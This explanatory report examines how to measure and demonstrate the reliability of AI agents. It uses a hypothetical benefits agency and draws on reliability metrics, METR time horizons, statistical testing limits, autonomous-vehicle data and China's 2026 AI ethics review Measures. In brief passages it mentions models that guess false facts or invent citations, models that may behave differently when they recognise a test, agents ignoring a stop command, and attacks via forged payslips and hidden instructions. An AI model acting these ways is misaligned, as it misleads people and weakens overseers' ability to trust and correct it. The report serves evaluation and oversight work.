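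A is usually easier to manage. If its errors all concern self-employed applicants, the agency can send those claims to caseworkers and let A decide the rest, but no such rule would work for B. B's errors, however, are easier to reduce by repetition. If B decided each claim five times and the agency took the majority answer, about 94 per cent of decisions would be right, provided the runs were independent. A would repeat the same wrong answer all five times, and the applicants affected would get it again whenever they reapplied.

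The 17 per cent figure is for repeats of the same claim. Over eight different claims chosen at random, A and B each have about a 17 per cent chance of making no mistake. The agency therefore needs the error rate, not outcome consistency, to estimate how many wrong decisions to expect in a day.

The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs per claim, B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would get some claims right all five times by luck. Scores are comparable only if the testers used the same number of runs. An early preprint by Rabanser and colleagues calculated this score incorrectly, so scores quoted from it may be wrong.

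Two metrics compare the steps the agent takes across runs. One compares how often the agent uses each type of action, and the other compares the order of the actions. Suppose the benefits agent reads the payslip, checks the tax register, calculates and drafts in one run, but checks the register before reading the payslip in the next. The frequencies are identical, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four steps, so the order score is 0.5. An auditor may care about the order even when the payment is right, for example if the law requires an identity check before anyone opens a tax record.

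Resource consistency measures how much successful runs vary in cost, time and number of tool calls. If the standard deviation of each is half its mean, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\; 1\right)$$

Testers measure fault robustness by making tools time out or return errors. A brittle benefits agent might treat a timeout from the tax register as "no income" and overpay. Testers measure environment robustness by changing the form of the data but not its meaning, for example by reordering fields or writing dates differently. They measure prompt robustness by rephrasing the request.

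If a new date format reduces the agent's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, its ratio is 0.75. An agent that falls from 40 to 30 per cent has the same ratio, so the ratio means little without the normal accuracy beside it. The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If the new format made the agent fail on ten claims it used to get right and succeed on ten it used to get wrong, the ratio would be 1, although ten people would have lost money. To detect such changes, the agency should compare results claim by claim.

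These tests leave out deliberate attacks, so the agency would need separate ones with forged payslips and hidden instructions.

### Predictability

An agent is predictable in this sense if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. The tester asks the agent how confident it is after each task, sorts the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, and compares the mean confidence in each bin, $\bar c_b$, with the share of successes, $\bar y_b$. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$, the calibration error is

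$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

The calibration score is 1 minus the calibration error. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and gets 80 per cent right has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for choosing which results to check. The discrimination metric covers this by comparing every pair of one successful and one failed task and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success.

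The Brier score combines both aspects. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 80 per cent scores 0.84. Another agent, also right on 80 per cent of claims, might report 95 per cent confidence in every correct claim and 30 per cent in every wrong one. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.10, but its Brier score is 0.98. A caseworker who checked only its low-confidence claims would find every error. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall score.

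### Safety

Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of its stated rules. It overlaps with the count of out-of-scope actions in a controllability test. A breach counts even if nothing bad follows, as when the agent skips an identity check and the caller turns out to be genuine. Harm severity, $S_{\text{harm}}$, considers only the tasks with a breach. The tester gives the worst breach in each task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined score is

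$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The subtracted product is the probability of a breach times its average severity, a standard definition of risk. Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that commits a severe breach in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent. A benefits agency would hardly consider four misfiled letters as serious as one medical file sent to a stranger, so it should look at probability and severity separately.

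The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because severe failures are rare and an average would hide them. If an agent with an overall score of 0.80 did severe harm once in a hundred tasks, including a safety score of 0.99 would raise its total to about 0.85 and make it look more reliable. The researchers instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

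### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as refunds and booking changes.

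They ran each task five times and, where the supplier allowed it, switched off randomness in the model's choice of words. They also used another model to help write five paraphrases of each request, injected faults with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed data formats. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, even though the models had become much more accurate. The dimensions developed differently:

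| Dimension | What improved or was already high | What remained weak |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agents chose similar types of action in each run | Outcomes, order of actions and use of resources varied |
| Robustness | Most models coped well with faults and format changes | Many still failed when the request was reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models | Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and sometimes got worse |
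| Safety | Recent models broke far fewer rules | Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach |

Several of these results matter for a benefits office. Wrong refunds are similar to wrong benefit payments, and sensitivity to wording is a concern because claimants describe the same job loss in many ways. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which the paper attributes to large models having several ways to solve a task. On GAIA, costs became less predictable as tasks got harder.

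Part of the pattern may come from the consistency formula. When an agent's chance of success on every task improves from 20 to 50 per cent, its outcome consistency score falls from 0.36 to 0. If its chance then improves to 95 per cent, the score rises to 0.81. A model that starts to sometimes solve tasks it never solved before will therefore look less consistent, even though its users are no worse off. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency still partly depends on it. The high scores for faults and format changes also leave little room for the overall score to rise.

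According to the paper, separate reliability metrics would be unnecessary only if models had near-perfect accuracy, which they have not reached on realistic tasks. Until then, two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. This seems right, although how quickly reliability will improve as accuracy rises remains unclear.

The tests for each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. The language model that scored safety can also make mistakes. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it gives a correct answer with high confidence.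 The benefits agency would face the same problem if it tested its agent on closed claims that caseworkers had decided incorrectly.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR runs each agent six times on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

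$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures noted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. An agency that pays benefits is likely to want at least 99 per cent success, and extending the same curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would need many very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

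At its 50 per cent horizon, a model can still succeed or fail consistently on most individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome consistency formula would give these results a score between roughly 0.67 and 0.81, so GPT-5 was closer to agent A than to agent B.

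Time horizon estimates for newer models are longer and less certain. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50 per cent success and 63 minutes for 80 per cent. After METR corrected a calculation error in early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50 per cent horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so few were left to show its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

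In November, METR updated the test to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve quickly but were weaker on work that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In the case of the benefits agent, a program can check whether it added up payslips correctly, but not whether it was right to decide that two people live as a couple.

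The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. A small gain in ability can therefore produce a large jump in the horizon within this range, which includes GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon.

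### Newer models on real work

Companies have begun to measure how often agents finish real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. A single rate for the agent would have hidden this difference, just as a single rate for all benefit claims could hide differences between types of claim.

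*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal data with forecasts based on METR's chart. An extrapolation to September 2026 gave an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, which came from a general index of model ability. The two kinds of test also count success differently. OpenAI counts only work that needed no human help, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that a program can score. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

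The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The benefits agency would need its own version of this test, since a model that falls short of Epoch's standard might still handle simple housing claims well.

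### Guessing instead of declining

A system that lacks a fact can either guess or decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives the other three. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

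| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 |

These models are all among the strongest available, so high capability doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer when it should. But the rate has to appear alongside accuracy, because a model that answered 95 per cent of questions correctly and guessed at 59 per cent of the rest would give about 30 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon in the table.

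The benefits agent looks up most facts in registers, so its guessing rate could be much lower. The agency could measure this rate by removing a necessary payslip from each claim in a test set, then counting how often the agent asks for the payslip and how often it makes up an income.

### Two failures in government

One failure that Rabanser and colleagues cite is New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses illegal advice. The compliance metric would have been the best way to catch the problem. City lawyers could have written questions with known legal answers, put them to the chatbot and counted the replies that advised breaking the law. Measuring outcome consistency could have failed to reveal the problem, because a chatbot that gives the same illegal advice every time scores 1. Calibration would have helped only if the chatbot had stated its confidence and the city had compared it with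 the lawyers' answers.

A report that Deloitte prepared for the Australian government cited works that don't exist and included an invented court quotation. Pan and colleagues describe these as apparent AI-generated errors and classify the case mainly as a failure of provenance, meaning that nobody could trace the statements to real sources. Deloitte might have been more wary of the tool if it had seen a high guessing rate beforehand, but that rate would not have shown which references were false. Measuring the share of references that a checker can find and that support the text would have caught them. This indicator also fits under compliance if the definition of failure includes an unsupported source.

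The benefits agency can apply the same check to decision letters. A script could look up every regulation the agent cites and compare any quoted words with the official text. This would catch any invented paragraph before the letter went out, but a caseworker would still have to judge whether a real paragraph applied to the claimant.

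## How much testing would establish a stated failure rate?

Once the benefits agency has chosen a reliability indicator and set a limit for it, it has to decide how many claims to test. A hundred tests without a failure can't rule out a 2 per cent failure rate, because an agent with that rate would pass them all 13 per cent of the time. They do make much higher rates implausible, and a short formula gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

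### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the agent fails on a claim drawn at random. If the tests are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the highest $p$ that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After $n$ tests without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. About 300 tests without failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent (the exact number is 299), and about 3,000 support a claim of at most 0.1 per cent. For a system that runs continuously, the same rule applies to hours of operation instead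 of tests. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years.

The 95 per cent figure describes the method, not the particular agent. If an agent's failure rate were above the limit, a tester who always followed the rule would pass it no more than 5 per cent of the time.

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the agency would need 473 tests instead of 299 to support the 1 per cent claim. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests and so needing the longer test. The agency should set the number of tests and the number of failures it will allow before it starts, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good no longer has a 95 per cent bound.

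### Very low failure rates

Civil aviation often requires that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive. At that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

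In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Reliability growth models use the intervals between past failures to predict the failure rate after the latest repair, and Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even if repairs continued to help at the rate the model predicted, finding the last fault that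 had to be repaired for each program to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that often cause errors are found early, and those that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge of a system should expect after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

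$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of lasting another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first, or some other reason to trust the system.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common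 as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for a claim about injuries.

Similarly, the benefits agency can run 300 or even 3,000 test claims, which is enough to test a limit on ordinary errors. But it might also want to promise that the agent sends a medical file to a stranger no more than once in 100,000 claims, and that would take 300,000 test claims in which the agent never makes this mistake.

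*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Looking back on their earlier work after almost two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier plant. The lowest failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they rejected the common reading of their work as setting one fixed limit for all cases.

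### Prior evidence and accelerated tests

A supplier's record is one reason to trust a system before testing it. If $n$ earlier products all met their target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes out of five, the sixth product still has a one-in-seven chance of missing its target. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In their analysis, adding a long failure-free test to a good record increases confidence, but not dramatically.

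Faster testing helps more when the system handles separate cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets even the aviation target. They added that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test. The benefits agent may decide 3,000 claims overnight, but if an expert needs half an hour to establish the correct decision on each, the answer key alone takes 1,500 hours. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was increasingly whether the simulator and the answer key were correct.

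Testers can also concentrate on difficult conditions. If the tax register times out during 1 per cent of claims, a random sample would need about 30,000 claims to include 300 timeouts, but testers can cause 300 timeouts deliberately. If the agent handles them all correctly, its failure rate during timeouts is below 1 per cent, and timeouts add less than 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The second figure depends on the estimate of how often timeouts happen.

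Software that passes an accelerated test may still fail under normal conditions, whereas a bridge that holds twice the normal load will also hold the normal one. Software failures tend to come from particular combinations of inputs, not from too much of some measurable stress. For example, an agent that handles 300 timeouts may still fail on an ordinary claim with two payslips from the same month.

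### Where the calculation fails for AI systems

The rule of three assumes that testers draw independent cases from the same mix as real use, and that the system does not change. AI agents make each of these assumptions harder to meet.

A test set with an unrepresentative mix of cases can give a misleading failure rate, however large it is. Suppose the benefits agent fails on 0.5 per cent of claims from employees and 8 per cent of claims from self-employed people. If self-employed people make up 5 per cent of the test set, the measured failure rate is about 0.9 per cent. If they make up 20 per cent of real applicants, the rate in service is 2 per cent. The measured rate can also be misleading when the mix is right, if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

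Test claims are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If testers write 30 claims and make ten variants of each, and the variants of each claim always succeed or fail together, then 300 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Shared failures also weaken the case for running several copies of an agent and taking the majority answer. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Copies of one AI model have even more in common, and Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents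 built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. A long test without a joint failure would not prove independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. If one forged payslip layout in a million fools the agent, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that layout can use it every time and sell it to others. The failure rate then depends on how many people know about it. Pan and colleagues also warn that malicious content can keep affecting an agent's memory and actions after it is gone, so one malicious document might cause errors in later claims. The agency needs testers who try to make the agent fail, and it should report what they tried and how long it took them separately from the failure rate.

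**Updates.** Test evidence stops being valid when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues count a changed tool or workflow as a change, as well as a new model. A repair also counts, because it can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. If the agency tested each version on 3,000 new claims and its supplier changed the model every month, experts would spend 1,500 hours a month on answer keys, roughly the work of ten full-time staff. Reusing the old claims takes less work and shows whether the agent has become worse at them. But once developers have adjusted the agent to pass those claims, the claims are no longer a random sample.

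### Field monitoring and the autonomous-vehicle case

Real use provides far more cases than any test, and in the proportions that occur in practice. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The reported reduction implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95 per cent upper bound for three events is about 0.03 per million miles, still well below the estimate for human drivers.

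An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also favoured the company, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These results are strong evidence about injuries where Waymo operates. They do not settle the question about deaths, because the company's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. The cars also drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts noted in Quartz (2026), so the evidence is limited to those conditions. Passengers and pedestrians were exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated, whereas Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company could show before release.

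Raw counts of failures can mislead even when the record is complete. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They divided each company's monthly count by the miles its cars had driven, then estimated how the rate changed from month to month. The ranges in the last column are calculated from their standard errors.

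| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high because its cars had driven far less.

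Waymo seemed to be improving slightly under the simplest statistical model, which treats disengagements as independent events. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model allows, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that Cruise and Pony AI had measurably improved, but that Waymo's data at that time justified only continued monitoring, not a report of progress. Disengagements are also not crashes, and counting them misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

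For AI agents, exposure could be measured in claims, hours of work or tool calls instead of miles, but incident reports rarely include any of these. Twelve wrongful refusals would be a rate of 1.2% in 1,000 claims but 0.012% in 100,000. Collections of incidents can therefore show how agents fail but not how often. Pan and colleagues found no field repository that links each agent failure to the agent's exposure, software version, tools and settings, and they consider this gap a bigger obstacle than the lack of statistical methods.

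The benefits agency could build such a record for its own agent. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen decisions each month and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1 per cent after one month and under 0.1 per cent after a year. If the agent were updated in month seven, only the later months would provide direct evidence about the new version. The audit would find common errors but probably not a rare disclosure of medical records, so the agency would also need a control that checks messages before they are sent.

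### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured written argument that states a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the assumptions connecting them. It lets an agency combine tests, field records and knowledge of the design when none of them is enough alone. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and crash data as a check afterwards.

Pan and colleagues wrote a short "reliability case" for the California data, stating the intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, metrics, source of evidence, monitoring and limits. They recommend writing such a case before giving a system more autonomy. A case for the benefits agent might state that it wrongly decides at most 1 per cent of employees' housing claims. It would also identify the software version, explain how testers chose the claims and who established the right answers, and list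 the changes after which the evidence would no longer apply.

A well-organised case can still be weak. Littlewood and Strigini criticised safety arguments for combining different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. In 2011 they argued that engineers should put probabilities on their doubts about the argument itself. For example, if the agency sees a 10 per cent chance that its answer key is unreliable, tests marked with that key cannot by themselves raise its confidence much above 90 per cent, however many it runs. Having a second team independently decide a sample of claims would then be more useful than running another thousand tests.

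Some engineers oppose such numbers for design faults because they think the figures waste effort and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful. An agency could then decline to deploy the system or openly accept a less strict requirement at first, which they regard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Pan and colleagues would limit early use to tasks that a person confirms, and block irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field. The benefits agent could begin by drafting decisions for caseworkers, and start paying simple claims alone only after an agreed number of audited drafts had met the limit.

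## How does China's ethics review check for control and reliability?

In China, ethics committees judge the evidence for an AI project. Ten government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted trial Measures for AI ethics review and services on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. They published the text in early April. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes the Measures as the country's first dedicated regulations in this area. The Measures have more force than the 2021 Norms because organisations must apply for review and a committee can reject a project. Article 15(3) lists what committees should examine for controllability and trustworthiness, but it sets no metric or threshold.

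### Who applies and who decides

The Measures cover AI research, development and related activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial English translation. The project leader applies to their organisation's ethics committee. If the organisation has no committee, or the committee can't handle the case, the application goes to a service centre, which reviews projects for other organisations under official supervision.

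Organisations working on AI seem to need an ethics committee only if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. This condition comes from the general rules on ethics review that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2023, which the Measures refer to. Organisations outside the fields listed in those rules may set up a committee if they need one. The commentary by Geopolitechs describes a broader duty that covers all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI.

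An application contains a project plan, a risk assessment with plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written promise to follow ethical rules. At least five committee members meet to discuss it, and must include people from different fields, such as AI technology, ethics and law. They have 30 calendar days to approve the project, approve it after changes or reject it, and can extend the deadline for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

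After approval, the committee generally reviews the project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks have changed. Project leaders must report such changes. Two committee members can review a minor modification under a simplified procedure if it does not worsen the balance of risks and benefits. The Measures do not specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as minor. If a supplier updated its model monthly, a project could go through a dozen versions between annual reviews.

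Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A provincial authority or the responsible national department convenes the experts, who have another 30 days. They assess whether the first committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable. The Measures do not require them to test the system. The first committee then bases its final decision on their opinion. Follow-up reviews of these projects generally take place at least every six months.

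The benefits agent is a borderline case. It pays simple claims by itself, so it is arguably highly autonomous, but a wrong refusal endangers a claimant's health only indirectly. A system that decided which patients to treat first would fit the category much more clearly.

Article 26 lets a system skip the second review if the government already requires registration, filing or approval, as it does for generative AI services, and that procedure covers compliance with ethical requirements. The first review still applies. The exemption saves work, but control and robustness get less scrutiny if the other procedure examines them less well than the experts would.

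The Measures also have no penalties of their own, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Authorities punish violations under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. An agency whose agent leaked tax records could clearly face a penalty under such laws, but it is harder to see which would apply if the agent merely ignored a caseworker's stop command. More immediately, the ethics committee can suspend the project, although the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants the project to succeed. The Measures require the organisation to ensure that its committee can work independently.

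### How the wording changed

The government published a draft in August 2025, which CSET translated in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Article 15(2) of the draft covered control and trustworthiness. The table compares that article with the basic requirement in the 2021 Norms and with the final text.

| Subject | 2021 Norms, Article 3(IV) | 2025 draft, Article 15(2) | 2026 Measures, Article 15(3) |
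|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Nothing | Robust design and other measures so that systems withstand open environments, extreme conditions and disruption | Whether systems are robust enough to cope with the same three things |
| Human control | People may refuse the service, withdraw from it or stop it | End-users can control, guide and intervene in basic operations | Whether users can do so |
| Emergencies | Nothing | "Timely remedial measures can be taken" | Whether monitoring and emergency plans "have been formulated" |

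The Measures add reliability to the provision by covering robustness, which the 2021 committee had left to a separate article for developers. They also replace the rights of "humans" with the abilities of "users". Article 15(3) does not include a claimant's right to refuse the AI and deal with a person, or an explicit power to stop the system. Stopping the system is presumably a form of intervention, but an applicant could argue that changing an instruction is enough.

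The final text is weaker than the draft on emergencies. The draft required the applicant to be able to act in time, and another paragraph of Article 15 required an emergency plan to be scientific, suited to the circumstances and feasible in operation. The final Article 15(3) requires committees to check only that a plan exists. A benefits agency could meet this requirement with a plan that would fail at weekends because it relies on telephoning a supplier whose office is closed then.

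The final version also drops misuse from its description of the risk assessment. It refers to the technology's expected application, where the draft asked applicants to assess risks from its "intended use, misuse, and abuse". Different people translated the two texts, so small differences in wording mean little, but this one probably reflects a change in substance. A committee can still ask about forged payslips, because forgery is an "interfering factor", but the applicant no longer has a clear duty to raise the subject.

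### The benefits agent before a committee

Suppose the benefits agency is in China and its own team is building the agent. Applicants describe the product they intend to make and their "testing and evaluation methods", so the committee may have no agent to test and no results to judge. The committee could withhold approval until the team adds a pre-launch test to its plan, with a pass mark and a date for reporting the results. If it approves the methods alone, it may not see any results until the follow-up review up to a year later, when the agent may already be paying claims.

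If the agency bought a finished agent instead, the supplier would probably apply for the review, because the Measures cover scientific and technological activities and do not clearly state whether using a finished product is one. The supplier's committee would then judge the system, possibly without knowing the agency's registers, staff or claimants.

To check robustness, the team has to turn "open environments", "extreme situations" and "interfering factors" into tests. For an open environment, it could use real applications from the past month, including payslips from abroad and photographs of crumpled documents. For an extreme situation, it could replay the week after a large factory closes, with ten times the usual number of claims, and switch off the tax register halfway through. Interfering factors could include damaged files, forged payslips and instructions hidden in attachments.

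A statement that the agent "uses a robust architecture" would be weak evidence. Test results for each condition would be much better, reported with the number of claims, the definition of failure and the software version. If the agent made no wrong payment in 300 independently chosen claims under each of the first two conditions, the committee could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in each was at most about 1 per cent. For deliberate attacks, it should ask what the attackers tried and what worked. Under Article 15(3), a committee could accept a 1 per cent failure rate or reject it because the agent's decisions determine whether people can pay their rent.

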